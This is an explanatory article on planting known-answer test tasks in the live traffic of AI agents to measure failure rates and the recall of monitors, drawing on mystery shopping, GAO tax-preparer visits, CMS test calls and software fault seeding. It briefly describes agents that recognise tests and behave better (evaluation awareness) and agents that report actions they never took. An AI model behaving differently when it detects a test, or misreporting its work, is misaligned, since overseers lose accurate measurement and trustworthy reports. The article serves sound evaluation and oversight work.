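# Seeding known-answer tasks into the live traffic of AI agents

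## What is a seeded known-answer task?

A seeded known-answer task is a test case that a tester places among an AI agent's real work after establishing the correct result. Testers use these tasks to find out how often an agent fails once people depend on it. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools, such as a customer database or a code editor. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work for its users or staff.

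A deployer can usually read everything its agent did, including its messages, database queries and payments. It seldom knows what the agent should have done, because that depends on facts and rules that somebody would have to look up again for each case. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, count this missing "ground truth" among the barriers to monitoring. In live use, correct answers tend to be late, expensive or unavailable. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, describe an AI insurance agent whose developers learn of its mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. Coding agents are a rare exception, because developers can check their code by compiling it and running tests.

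Most deployers therefore rely on people to check the work. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected outputs, and 74% of the practitioners who answered their survey question on evaluation used human checking. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 63% doubted that a model update improved their product.

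Human checking is slow, and reviewers don't always agree. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators needed about 20 minutes for each run of a simulated customer-support agent, although they only had to review errors that a model had already flagged. At that pace, a thousand runs take more than 300 hours. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether agents operating a phone had succeeded, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. Nearly half of those runs were failures, so the figure may not carry over to a more reliable agent, but disagreement on one run in nine would make it hard to measure a failure rate of one in fifty. User complaints are a poor substitute for checking. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls user feedback "sparse and self-selected",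 and some errors will rarely draw a complaint, such as a refund given to a customer who had no right to it.

Seeding reverses the order of work, so the tester starts from an outcome that is beyond dispute and builds a task that should lead to it. Live traffic is all the tasks that reach a deployed agent. Most of them are organic tasks, which real users bring for their own purposes. A seeded task is one that a tester places in live traffic and whose correct outcome the tester knows beforehand. The answer key is the record of what counts as that outcome. Mystery shopping, in which an evaluator poses as an ordinary customer, uses the same idea. So do test purchases, which authorities or researchers make to see whether a seller follows the rules, and the old practice of planting bugs in software to see how many a review finds.

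### A refund request from start to finish

Suppose an online shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. Its support agent can look up orders, read the returns policy, issue refunds and pass cases to staff. A tester creates a test account with an order that is recorded in the shop's system as delivered 45 days ago.

The tester writes the answer key before sending anything: no refund leaves the shop's account, and the reply does not promise one. The request must leave no other correct outcome open. If the message hinted that the goods were faulty, a different rule might apply and a refund might be right. So the tester writes that the item works and that the buyer has changed her mind. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) also checked the wording of the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, a widely used set of simulated support tasks. They ran each task more than 40 times and inspected those on which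 the agent rarely or never succeeded.

The tester then sends the request through the chat window that every customer uses, answers whatever the agent asks, and waits for the case to close. Afterwards, the tester checks both the reply and the payment ledger. Anthropic's guide defines the outcome of a task as the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent said about it. Engineers at Salesforce, a maker of business software, describe how two runs of one agent with identical code and instructions can differ, with one making the tool call and the other only reporting that it did. In the refund case, the agent fails if it politely refuses the refund but issues the payment anyway, or if it promises the refund but never issues it.

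It is harder to decide whether the key should also cover the steps the agent takes. Yao and colleagues point out that the final database can be correct even when the agent has broken policy, for instance by acting without the user's confirmation. In the shop, an agent that refused the refund without opening the order would have been right by luck, so the tester could require it to look up the delivery date. Anthropic warns against prescribing an exact sequence of steps, since agents often find valid solutions that the test's designers did not foresee.

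One such request shows little, so the tester would send many, with different goods and wordings. Some would be for orders that arrived 20 days ago, for which a refund is due, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

### Benchmarks, copied traffic and model judges

*LLM Evals* (2026), a guide from LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, divides evaluation into two stages. Before release, a team runs its agent on saved examples with known-good answers. After release, it scores real runs, for which it rarely has a correct answer to compare. Seeding combines the two by putting tasks with known answers into live traffic. The table compares it with the three most similar methods.

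| Method | Does the tester know the correct outcome beforehand? | Does the live system do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | Yes | No, the agent works in a simulation or test environment |
| New version on copied traffic, replies withheld | No | No, the new version runs beside it |
| Model as judge of organic runs | No | Yes |
| Seeded task | Yes | Yes |

An offline benchmark such as τ-bench has an answer key as reliable as a seeded task's. A language model plays the customer in 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and a program compares the final database with the one correct end state. But the shop, its orders and its rules are invented. A deployer can build a closer imitation of its own business and still miss faults that exist only in the live system, such as an outdated policy document or a broken connection to the payment system.

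In shadow testing, as the vendors Prefactor and CallSphere describe it, a new version of the agent receives a copy of live requests, and customers never see its replies. The tasks are real, but nobody has written down their correct outcomes, so when the new and live versions differ, the comparison alone can't show which was right. The new version also must not issue real refunds, or some customers would get their money twice, so it works with simulated results from the point where it would have acted. In a longer conversation, the customer's next message responds to the live version's reply and may not fit what the new version wrote.

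The most convenient method is to have a second model score organic runs. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a typical product, which samples a share of live runs about every ten minutes, scores them on measures such as safety and sends the scores to a dashboard. This covers the live system and real users at a scale no human team could match, but each score is the judgment of another fallible model.

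How often a judge errs depends a good deal on what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a refund desk where the correctness of every run was known by construction. A judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged 33 of 100 faultless runs. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged none of them and caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. However, it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in the replies. These were small open models, and a stronger judge may well do better. In the tests by Pisupati and colleagues, the strongest judge's flags matched human judgments of where an error was about 88% of the time, and of why it was an error about 65% of the time.

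### What a tester can measure

The simplest use of seeded tasks is to measure an agent's failure rate. If the agent gets 12 of 200 seeded tasks wrong, it fails on 6% of them. Applying that rate to organic tasks requires a further argument about how similar they are to the seeded ones. Testers usually compute the rate separately for each stratum (a group of similar tasks, such as refund requests), because an agent may handle address changes correctly but make mistakes on refunds.

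Seeded tasks don't have to match real ones as closely when they are used to track changes in the error rate over time. Even if the seeded refund requests are easier than real ones, a rise from 6% to 15% on the same requests after a change of model is a warning, provided that the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Stauber, a senior director at Salesforce, describes a programme of this sort. Twice a month, his team puts several hundred invented customer questions to the company's live help agent and checks the answers against criteria that experts have approved. The share of answers that met the criteria was 60% in October 2025 and 76% in a later test, but the gain may not be entirely due to improvement in the agent, because the team keeps updating the list of questions. The scoring is also less definite than a check against a ledger. An AI judge applies the criteria to the first answer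 only, and the team has found "false failures" in which the agent had been right.

Seeding can also test the monitor, the staff or software that checks the agent's runs for failures. The test measures recall, the share of actual failures that the monitor catches. If the monitor flagged 9 of the agent's 12 failures on seeded tasks, its recall on them would be 75%. But 12 is a small sample, and a better agent would produce even fewer failures. A tester can therefore create seeded failures, which are runs known to have gone wrong, and mix them into the runs that the monitor checks.

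Recall alone can flatter a monitor that raises the alarm at random. Mohammadi's remedy is to plant each fault in a copy of a correct run and to subtract:

paired discrimination = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their correct originals flagged)

On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge that read only the reply had a recall of 34% to 76%, but it flagged the correct originals exactly as often, so its paired discrimination was zero.

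Without planted faults, a failure to detect errors can go unnoticed. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports a test with synthetic bundles of financial audit documents, 20 of them clean and 100 with one planted error each. The bundles with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones, which only someone with the answer key could have discovered.

### Who does the testing

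The deployer is in the best position to seed these tasks. The shop can create the account and the order, read the ledger and the agent's logs, test its own monitor on seeded failures, and later remove the test orders from its sales figures. But it can see little of the model itself if it rents the model from another company, and it can choose tasks on which it expects to look good.

A model provider, the company that trains and supplies the underlying model, can examine the model's internals and change its training, but it does not control the shop's policy, orders or payments. Rao and colleagues cite the finding that developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them. Privacy promises to business customers may prevent even that. To seed the refund request, the provider would need the shop's cooperation or would have to submit the request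 as a customer.

Outsiders such as regulators, journalists and researchers are in this position. An outsider has to buy something, wait 45 days, ask for the refund and then look at a bank statement. The statement is good evidence of whether money moved, but it doesn't show whether the agent checked the delivery date or whether a monitor noticed a wrongful payment. Without access to the shop's records, an outsider can therefore estimate a failure rate and follow it over time but cannot measure recall. However, an outsider has no obligations to the shop and doesn't have to tell it about the test.

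Seeded tasks offer the certainty of an answer key, but they have four drawbacks, whoever does the testing. First, tasks with only one correct outcome may be tidier than those customers bring, in which case the results will not represent organic traffic. Second, the agent may recognise the test and behave better than usual. A model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Third, every seeded task takes staff time and computing, and the rarer the failures, the more tasks are needed to find any. Fourth, the tests run in a working business and involve people who have not agreed to take part, such as the employee who picks up an escalated case and the customer waiting behind it in the queue.

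## What do mystery shopping and test purchases measure?

Companies and public authorities were sending testers posing as customers to human staff long before anyone seeded tasks for an AI agent. Some of these programmes check staff against a known correct outcome, and their records give a good idea of what such a test can establish and where it goes wrong.

A mystery-shopping programme starts with a scenario that sets out who the shopper pretends to be, what she wants and what she will reveal about herself. The script gives her an opening request and answers to the questions that staff are likely to ask. The organiser trains all the shoppers to play the part in the same way, because if one mentions that she is in a hurry and another doesn't, a difference between two branches may come from the shoppers. Each shopper fills in a checklist straight after the visit. The organiser also decides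 how many visits each branch gets and spreads them over different days and hours, since a branch that serves people well on a quiet Tuesday morning may not do so on a Saturday afternoon.

The usual checklist scores conduct, such as whether the clerk greeted the customer, asked what she needed and mentioned the guarantee. A shopper can complete it without knowing whether the advice was good, so a bank clerk can earn full marks while recommending an unsuitable account. This would be a poor test for an AI agent, because language models are rarely rude and the mistakes that cost money are more likely to be in what the agent did than in how it spoke.

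Test purchases have an answer key, usually a very short one. When an inspector sends a 15-year-old volunteer into a shop to ask for cigarettes, the only correct outcome is a refusal. But a shop that refused everybody would pass. Also, few services have a rule as simple as an age limit. Tax returns, medical consultations and calls to an insurer are closer to the work deployers give agents, and testers have found ways to establish the correct outcome for each.

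### Tax returns with a known refund

In early 2014, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary taxpayers at 19 tax-preparation offices. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (McTigue, 2014) presented the results to a Senate committee. In one of GAO's two scenarios, the client was a waitress and single mother whose cash tips did not appear on her wage statement, and only one of her two children lived with her. In the other, the client was a mechanic with a wife and three children, and both spouses earned money on the side.

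GAO prepared the correct return for each scenario with help from tax experts and consulted Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation to make sure the return followed the tax code. The investigators also had instructions for answering the preparers' questions, so that no preparer could legitimately reach a different result. GAO chose the offices at random from chains with at least ten locations in one metropolitan area. The state had no income tax, which removed one complication, and it did not regulate tax preparers.

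| Scenario | Visits | Correct refund | Refunds the preparers calculated | Correct refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitress | 10 | $3,804 | $3,752 to $7,522 | 1 |
| Mechanic | 9 | $2,351 | $2,351 to $5,632 | 1 |

Only 2 of the 19 preparers got the refund right, and one of those two refunds was a dollar too high, which GAO attributed to rounding. Another four came within $52 of the correct amount. The remaining 13 overstated the refund by $100 or more, seven of them by more than $2,600.

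Because the answer key covered the whole return, GAO could also see where the errors came from. Four of the waitress's refunds were too high by exactly $654 because the preparers left out her cash tips. Three were too high by exactly $3,718 because the preparers left out the tips and also claimed a tax credit for the child who lived elsewhere. When different offices reach the same wrong total, a shared misunderstanding of the rules, or a shared willingness to bend them, is a more likely cause than arithmetic mistakes. Two of the mechanic's preparers can hardly have acted out of ignorance, because they showed him his refund with and without the side income and then left the income out.

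The failure rate depends on which part of the return is scored. Of the 19 preparers, 17 got the refund wrong, but 17 chose the right form and 18 chose correctly between the standard deduction and an itemised one. All 19 were right to claim no credit for childcare, but many of them gave the wrong reason, which was that the client did not have the childminder's Social Security number. A parent who has tried and failed to obtain the number can still claim the credit, so the same preparers might have turned down a client who was entitled to it. The support agent that refuses a refund without opening the order presents the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The tester needs a second scenario in which the faulty reasoning leads to the wrong outcome.

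McTigue compared the visits with audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. From IRS audits of a sample of returns for 2006 to 2009, GAO estimated that 60% of those completed by paid preparers contained errors, well below the 17 of 19 in the undercover visits. The figures don't contradict each other, because the audits covered a much broader range of returns. GAO built its scenarios around common tax issues such as tips and side income, visited only chains in one city, and warned against generalising from the 19 visits. However, the audits could not always establish who was to blame, because a customer may not have told the preparer about tips that an auditor later found. GAO's investigators had told the preparers about their tips. A known-answer test covers a narrower range of cases, but the tester controls what the customer says and can therefore attribute the error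 to the service.

### Patients with a known illness

Medical researchers use standardised patients, actors trained to present a particular condition, so that they know the correct outcome in advance. Each actor learns a set medical history that the doctor can draw out by asking. In the unannounced version, the doctor does not know which patient is the actor. Immediately after the visit, the actor records what the doctor did. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004) describes unannounced visits as the gold standard for measuring a physician's performance.

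The answer key for preventive care is longer and less exact than a refund total. *An Evaluation of Vignettes for Predicting Variation in the Quality of Preventive Care* (Dresselhaus, Peabody and colleagues, 2004) derived scoring criteria from national guidelines for 11 items, including vaccinations, cancer screening and personal behaviour. Each item on this checklist is something the guidelines call for, so the score reflects the quality of the care as well as the manner of the person giving it.

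Actors are expensive, so researchers have asked whether a cheaper method would work. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports a 1997 trial that compared these three methods for four common outpatient conditions. In a vignette, the doctor reads a written case and sets out what he or she would do. In chart abstraction, a reviewer scores the care from the medical record. A follow-up with 116 physicians at four medical centres used vignettes on a computer. According to UCSF, these were significantly more accurate than medical records when the researchers compared both with standardised patients. John Peabody, one of the researchers, concluded that medical records probably give an unrepresentative picture of what happens during a visit.

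For agents, the vignette corresponds to an offline benchmark, the medical record to the agent's own account of its work, and the actor to a seeded task. The records performed poorly, which is one more reason to check the payment ledger instead of relying on the agent's report that it issued a refund. The vignettes' good performance weakens the case for seeding live traffic, because it suggests that an offline benchmark, which is easier to run, can give results fairly close to those of a seeded task. It is uncertain how far this applies to agents, because a doctor brings the same training to the written case and the consulting room, whereas an agent in a simulated shop may have different data and tools from those it has in the real one.

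These comparisons also miss the actor's mistakes if they use the actor's report as the standard, because a vignette then counts as accurate when it agrees with the actor. Recording the visit can reveal these mistakes. In four Californian clinics, researchers compared reports by unannounced standardised patients with covert audio recordings of the same consultations.

Part of the work in this method is making the patient believable. A new patient may need a medical record, and somebody at the clinic may have to help create it. The tester in the refund example similarly has to enter a 45-day-old order in the shop's system, but a deployer can do this with a short program and repeat it for hundreds of orders.

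### Test calls to health insurers

The best-documented dispute over a known-answer test concerns a single telephone call. Many people on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for elderly people and some disabled people, choose a private insurer's plan through Medicare Advantage. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, rates these plans from one to five stars each year. The ratings help customers choose a plan, and plans with four or more stars also qualify for bonus payments. Since 2016, the ratings have depended partly on how well an insurer's call centre serves people who speak little English or who need a text telephone because of a hearing or speech disability.

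CMS, in its *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), explains how it tests this. Its callers place about 60 anonymous calls a year to each call centre, some by text telephone and the others in Spanish, Cantonese, Mandarin, Vietnamese, French or Tagalog. Once a caller reaches a representative, he asks an introductory question, for example whether this is the right person to ask about the plan's health benefits. The call counts as completed if the representative says yes within eight minutes, with or without an interpreter. The score is a simple proportion:

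raw score = completed calls ÷ attempted calls

CMS took some care to make the calls realistic. For example, if a recorded menu is only in English, a caller testing another language makes no selection, because a customer who knew no English could not follow the menu.

For the 2025 ratings, a call centre shared by seven UnitedHealthcare insurers received 64 test calls, 48 of them in foreign languages. In one, a French-speaking caller pressed 6 for French, heard a fragment of a voice, said "hello" or "allô", and waited in silence. The call centre hung up after about eight minutes, and CMS scored the call as unsuccessful. No other failed foreign-language call counted against the centre, but one was enough to rule out five stars on this measure. The resulting four stars lowered the overall rating of several plans by half a star, and the insurers sued in September 2024.

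On 22 November 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas decided the main point in the insurers' favour (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2024). Under CMS's published guidelines, a call connects when the caller reaches a representative, and CMS had conceded that this caller did. After that, the result depends on the response to the introductory question. The caller never asked it, so the representative could not have failed to answer it. CMS argued that nobody should have to ask questions on a silent line, and that the caller had thought he was on hold. Judge Jeremy Kernodle answered that CMS had written the guidelines and was responsible for any absurd results.

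The judge rejected another of the insurers' complaints, that CMS had thrown out a failed test call to a competitor, Elevance, in 2023 while keeping theirs. He found that the two cases differed because the call to Elevance had never connected and it was unclear whose equipment was at fault. He ordered CMS only to recalculate the ratings without the French call and publish them immediately.

The original score was probably a sound measurement, because a real French speaker who behaved as the caller did would have received no help. But CMS had not written down how to score a connected call on which neither side speaks, and it could not add a rule after seeing the result.

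CMS complied and also raised the ratings of seven contracts held by another insurer, Centene, which was still awaiting a ruling in its own lawsuit over a test call, as Becker's reported in *CMS ups UnitedHealth, Centene star ratings after court challenges*. The government filed an appeal in the UnitedHealthcare case on 21 January 2025 and withdrew it three days later, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) dismissed the appeal on 3 February.

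Under a rule of April 2026, CMS will drop the measure from the 2028 ratings onwards (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the American Hospital Association (2026), CMS is removing measures because they concern administrative processes or areas in which customers cannot tell one plan from another. In May 2026, a federal court in Georgia held that CMS had wrongly used 20 measures in rating another insurer, Clover. Mondaq's *Clover Health Decision Raises Significant Questions for CMS Star Ratings Framework* lists the call-centre measures among them. The court objected to the sources of the data and the lack of public consultation, which has no bearing on whether test calls are accurate. The government is appealing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS appeals court decision behind 2026 MA star ratings recalculations*.

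### How far to trust a visit

GAO visited each of 19 offices once, which gave it a rough picture of the chains in one city but couldn't show whether a given office would make the same mistake with the next client. CMS wanted to rate every centre, so it called each one about 60 times.

Even 60 calls are few when a single failure lowers a rating by a star. If a call centre deals properly with 99% of such calls, and failures are independent, it has a 47% chance of at least one failure in 64 calls. A slightly worse centre, at 98%, has a 27% chance of none. Their ranking could easily reverse from one year to the next without any change in their service. Federal rules require call centres to provide an interpreter within eight minutes on only 80% of the calls that need one, and 64 calls are plenty to tell a centre at that level from one at 99%. But the ratings also used those calls to separate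 excellent centres from very good ones, and 64 calls are too few for that.

The shopper is another source of error. Someone who completes a checklist after a visit has to remember who said what, and a pleasant or irritating clerk may bias the answers. In the UnitedHealthcare dispute, the caller noted during the call that a voice cut in for a second and the line then went silent. The insurers first blamed his equipment, and without further evidence there would have been only two conflicting accounts. But on the call centre's own recording, the caller was audible and the representative was not. The insurers dropped the argument and turned to the missing question.

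With the recording, the two sides still disagreed about whether the caller had said "hello" in English or "allô" in French, and CMS could not tell whether a representative had been on the line.

### What carries over to AI agents

A deployer who has the agent's logs and the payment ledger rarely has to rely on anyone's memory, and even an outsider can save the conversation. These records remove most of the uncertainty about what happened, but testers still have to decide how to score it.

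The silent French call has many possible counterparts in agent testing. The tester's own software may stall halfway through a conversation, the shop's order system may be down for maintenance, or the agent may ask a question that the script doesn't cover. Before sending the first task, the tester has to decide whether each kind of run counts as a failure, counts as a success or drops out of the sample. A tester who decides afterwards can improve the score by finding technical reasons to discard failures. If the aim is to test the model, a run in which the order system was down is invalid, but if the aim is to find out what customers experience, it should count.

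Repeating a test takes far less money and time with agents. The tax preparers charged between $160 and $587 for each return, about $6,700 for all 19, and each visit took up an investigator's time. Once a tester has built a refund request and its test account, a program can send hundreds of variants to the agent. This gives a much more precise estimate of how often the agent fails on that type of request, but not on types the tester didn't think of. Similarly, GAO would have learned little about how preparers handled the mechanic's side income by repeating the waitress's visit.

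The greatest difference is in how mistakes spread. A clerk who misunderstands the returns policy affects only the customers at one counter, and a colleague at the next may get it right. But an online shop's customers may all be talking to the same agent, with the same model, instructions and tools. If the instructions give the wrong return period, the agent will probably make the same mistake with every customer whose return falls between the wrong deadline and the correct one. The shared call centre was an intermediate case, since one failed call lowered the ratings of several plans.

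This makes a failure on a seeded task more informative than a bad visit to a branch, provided that it recurs when the tester repeats the task. One careless clerk is little evidence about a chain's other branches, but a repeatable fault in an agent affects every customer with that kind of request. It also means that scores go out of date faster. A chain's staff changes gradually, so last year's visits are still some guide to this year's service. But a deployer can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, and the previous day's results may then describe an agent that is no longer in use.

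## What can planted faults tell us about failures nobody has found?

Test calls and undercover visits measure how a service treats the testers. A deployer also wants to know how many mistakes in real customers' cases the staff or software checking the agent's work have missed. Long before AI agents existed, software engineers needed to know how many bugs they had missed, and one of their methods was to plant bugs deliberately.

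### Mills's estimate

Planted faults can be used to estimate what share of a program's genuine faults reviewers have found. Someone plants a known number of faults without telling the reviewers how many there are or where, and the share of planted faults they find serves as the estimate. According to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*, Harlan Mills, a programmer at IBM, proposed the method in 1972. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, traces it to his internal memoranda and to the way wildlife specialists count fish.

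Let S be the number of planted faults, s the number of those that the reviewers find, n the number of genuine faults they find, and N the unknown total of genuine faults. If the two shares are equal, then n / N = s / S, and therefore

N = n × S / s

Suppose the reviewers find 16 of 20 planted faults and 40 genuine ones. They caught 80% of the planted faults, so the 40 should be about 80% of all the genuine faults. That gives an estimate of 50 genuine faults, 10 of which nobody has found.

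With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is loose. Reviewers who find 16 of 20 may have a true detection rate from about 56% to 94% (the exact 95% interval). That puts the total number of genuine faults between 42 and 71, with 2 to 31 still hidden. A single planted fault can change the estimate substantially. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 80 genuine faults and 20 planted ones, and a reviewer finds 25 in all. If five of the 25 are planted, the estimate is 80, which is exactly right. If six are planted, it drops to 63, and if four are, it rises to 105.

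Planting more faults would narrow the range, but the estimate would still depend on the assumption that planted and genuine faults are equally easy to find. If the reviewers caught 80% of the planted faults but only half of the genuine ones, the 40 genuine faults they found would leave another 40 hidden. That is four times the estimate, and the reviewers' results would not reveal the error.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains the danger with a lake of chub and trout. Biologists tag and release 1,000 chub. Fishermen later catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, which suggests there are about 6,000 untagged chub in the lake. The same tags can't be used to count the trout unless trout are as easy to catch as chub. In Mills's method, the planted faults are the chub and the genuine faults are the trout. The count is also unreliable if the fishermen use special bait for chub,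 which is like testers designing their tests to catch the planted faults. The chapter concludes that such an estimate deserves little confidence but is still better than a guess.

The 1977 report also describes a method, credited to M. Hyman, that needs no planted faults. Two reviewers work independently. If one finds t faults, the other finds s, and c faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is s × t / c. A deployer could apply this to an agent by having two monitors check the same organic runs. But if some failures are harder to spot than others, both monitors will tend to find the same easy ones, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. If the monitors look for different things, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. Two monitors built on the same language model probably share many blind spots, so their agreement would make hidden failures look rarer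 than they are. A tester who suspects a particular blind spot can at least check for it by planting failures of that kind.

### Are planted faults as hard to find as genuine ones?

Researchers have compared planted and genuine faults in ordinary software, and the answer depends on who or what did the planting.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied Space, a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults found during testing and use. They also made thousands of faulty copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small automatic change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign in place of a minus. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests. The median set caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults, so Mills's estimate would have been nearly unbiased on this program.

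By contrast, they found that in seven smaller programs where experienced engineers had planted faults by hand, the average planted fault showed up in only 3.5% of the available tests, compared with 14% for the average real fault in Space. Part of the reason is that the researchers who first assembled the hand-planted faults threw out about 38% as too easy to detect and another 18% as too hard. If planted faults are harder to find than real ones, s is too small and Mills's formula gives too high a total. However, the real and hand-planted faults were in different programs, which may explain some of the gap.

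Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants, in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They found that tests that catch the mutants would also catch the real fault in 73% of cases. Another 10% of the real faults would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the researchers found no mutants that could stand in for the remaining 17%. A reviewer could therefore find every planted mutant and still miss real faults that no mutant resembles, which would make the estimated total number of faults too low.

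Just and colleagues also found that sets of tests that caught more mutants caught more real faults. But Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that larger sets of tests catch more of both. When they compared sets of the same size, in C programs as well as Java, the correlation was weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest mostly added noise. Similarly, a monitor that flags more runs will catch more planted failures and more genuine ones, so the two rates can rise together even if the planted failures are poor imitations.

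In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested eight fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by feeding software enormous numbers of generated inputs. Over more than 80 years of computing time, the fuzzers found most of the planted bugs in many of the programs. The same software also contained at least 50 publicly reported genuine bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

The difficulty of the genuine bugs explains only part of this. Most of them would have been detectable only with a memory checker that the researchers had not switched on, and 17 could be triggered only with command-line options that the experiment did not use. The position of the bugs also mattered. In the three programs with known genuine bugs, 172 of the 204 planted ones lay at most one step from code that the fuzzers reached easily. The planting software must ensure that a bug can be triggered,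 so it places bugs along a path that it has already recorded the program taking. The two genuine bugs that the researchers traced each lay at least two functions away from the easily reached code.

| Study | Who or what made the planted faults | Compared with genuine faults | Mills's total would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | Software making small random changes | About as easy to find, in one program | About right |
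| Andrews and colleagues | Engineers, after discarding easy and very hard faults | Harder to find | Too high |
| Just and colleagues | Software making small changes | No counterpart for some genuine faults | Too low |
| Bundt and colleagues | Software inserting bugs along a known path | Easier to find | Too low |

For agents, the estimate of undiscovered failures seems more likely to be too low than too high. Seeded failures will often come from a program that alters records in a few predictable ways, because that is the easiest method. The genuine failures that reach a monitor have also passed earlier checks. One program that Bundt and colleagues tested had been through years of public fuzzing, which had presumably removed its easy bugs. Similarly, if a shop automatically blocks refunds larger than the purchase price, the agent failures that remain will be less obvious.

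### Correcting a monitor's count of failures

A program under review contains a fixed set of faults, but an agent keeps producing new runs, so the deployer wants to estimate the share of runs that go wrong. The monitor replaces the reviewers, and its recall on the seeded failures in its queue replaces s / S.

Mills could treat everything his reviewers found as a genuine fault, because a programmer can usually confirm a bug. But a monitor also flags runs where the agent did nothing wrong. The tester can measure how often by putting runs known to be correct into the same queue.

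Let p be the true share of organic runs that failed, r the monitor's recall, and f the share of correct runs that it flags by mistake. The flagged runs consist of the failures it catches, p × r of all runs, and its false alarms, (1 − p) × f. The total share flagged, q, is therefore

q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of organic runs, has a recall of 80%, and flags 2% of correct runs. Then p = (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%.

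The monitor flags 500 of 10,000 organic runs. If 385 runs failed, it caught 308 of them, missed 77, and also flagged 192 of the 9,615 correct runs. The raw flag rate of 5% is then higher than the true failure rate of 3.85%, because false alarms outnumber missed failures. With a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the same 500 flags would mean a failure rate of 9.1%, much higher than the raw rate.

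The formula divides by r − f, which is Mohammadi's paired discrimination if the correct runs are the original versions of the seeded failures, before the faults were planted. When r − f is zero, no correction makes it possible to estimate a failure rate from the monitor's flags.

When failures are rare, nearly all runs are correct, so the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the monitor's false-alarm rate. In the example, a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 2% would cut the corrected failure rate from 3.8% to 1.3%. Two false alarms among 100 correct runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.2% to 7%, and the formula gives a negative failure rate if the false-alarm rate is above 5%. A tester who spends the whole budget on seeded failures will know the monitor's recall quite well but won't be able to estimate how often the agent fails.

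A deployer with enough staff can avoid this problem by having people check every flagged organic run. If they confirm 308 of the 500 flags as real failures, the false alarms are removed and Mills's reasoning is enough to estimate the total, 308 / 0.80 = 385. At the 20 minutes per run that annotators needed in the tests by Pisupati and colleagues, checking all 500 would take about 170 hours, but it would also give the deployer a list of real failures to fix.

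Both routes still rely on the assumption about chub and trout, that recall measured on planted faults also holds for organic failures. But recall can vary enormously from one kind of failure to another. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged but only 18% of the invented promises. A tester who planted equal numbers of the two would report a recall of 59%. If nine in ten organic failures were invented promises, recall on organic traffic would be only 26%, and the corrected count would be less than half the true number of failures. Reporting recall separately for each kind of failure would show this difference, but the tester would still need some idea of how common each kind is.

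How the tester makes the seeded failures also affects the result. The simplest method is to change one thing in the record of a correct run, such as the amount of a refund. No money has to move, because the monitor sees only the record. These edited records are the equivalent of mutants, and a careless edit can make them too easy to detect by leaving contradictions elsewhere in the record that no genuine failure would contain. Staff who write failures by hand may choose ingenious ones, as the engineers did. The tester can also replay the agent's own past mistakes, which looks like the most realistic option but includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. Recall measured on those will tend to overstate recall on the failures nobody has noticed, which the deployer is trying to count.

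### Fictional weapons in airport X-ray images

Airport security has used seeded failures in live work for many years, through a method called threat image projection. While an officer checks cabin bags, the X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The officer does not know which bags will be affected. If she reports the threat, she sees a message that it was fictional, and if she lets the bag pass, she is shown what she missed. The machine records each result, and over many shifts the airport gets a detection rate for each officer and each type of weapon.

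Without these images, the airport would learn almost nothing about what share of threats its officers catch, because real bombs in cabin bags are extremely rare and the airport seldom hears about weapons its officers miss. A deployer whose agent seldom fails is in a similar position.

Showing officers fictional weapons also changes the detection rate being measured. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An officer who occasionally sees a fictional gun is therefore more likely to spot a real one than an officer who has not seen a gun in years. The measured detection rate applies to officers who are regularly shown fictional weapons, and it may fall if the airport stops showing them. Human reviewers of an agent's runs would probably react the same way, but the frequency of seeded failures should not affect a software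 monitor that judges each run separately.

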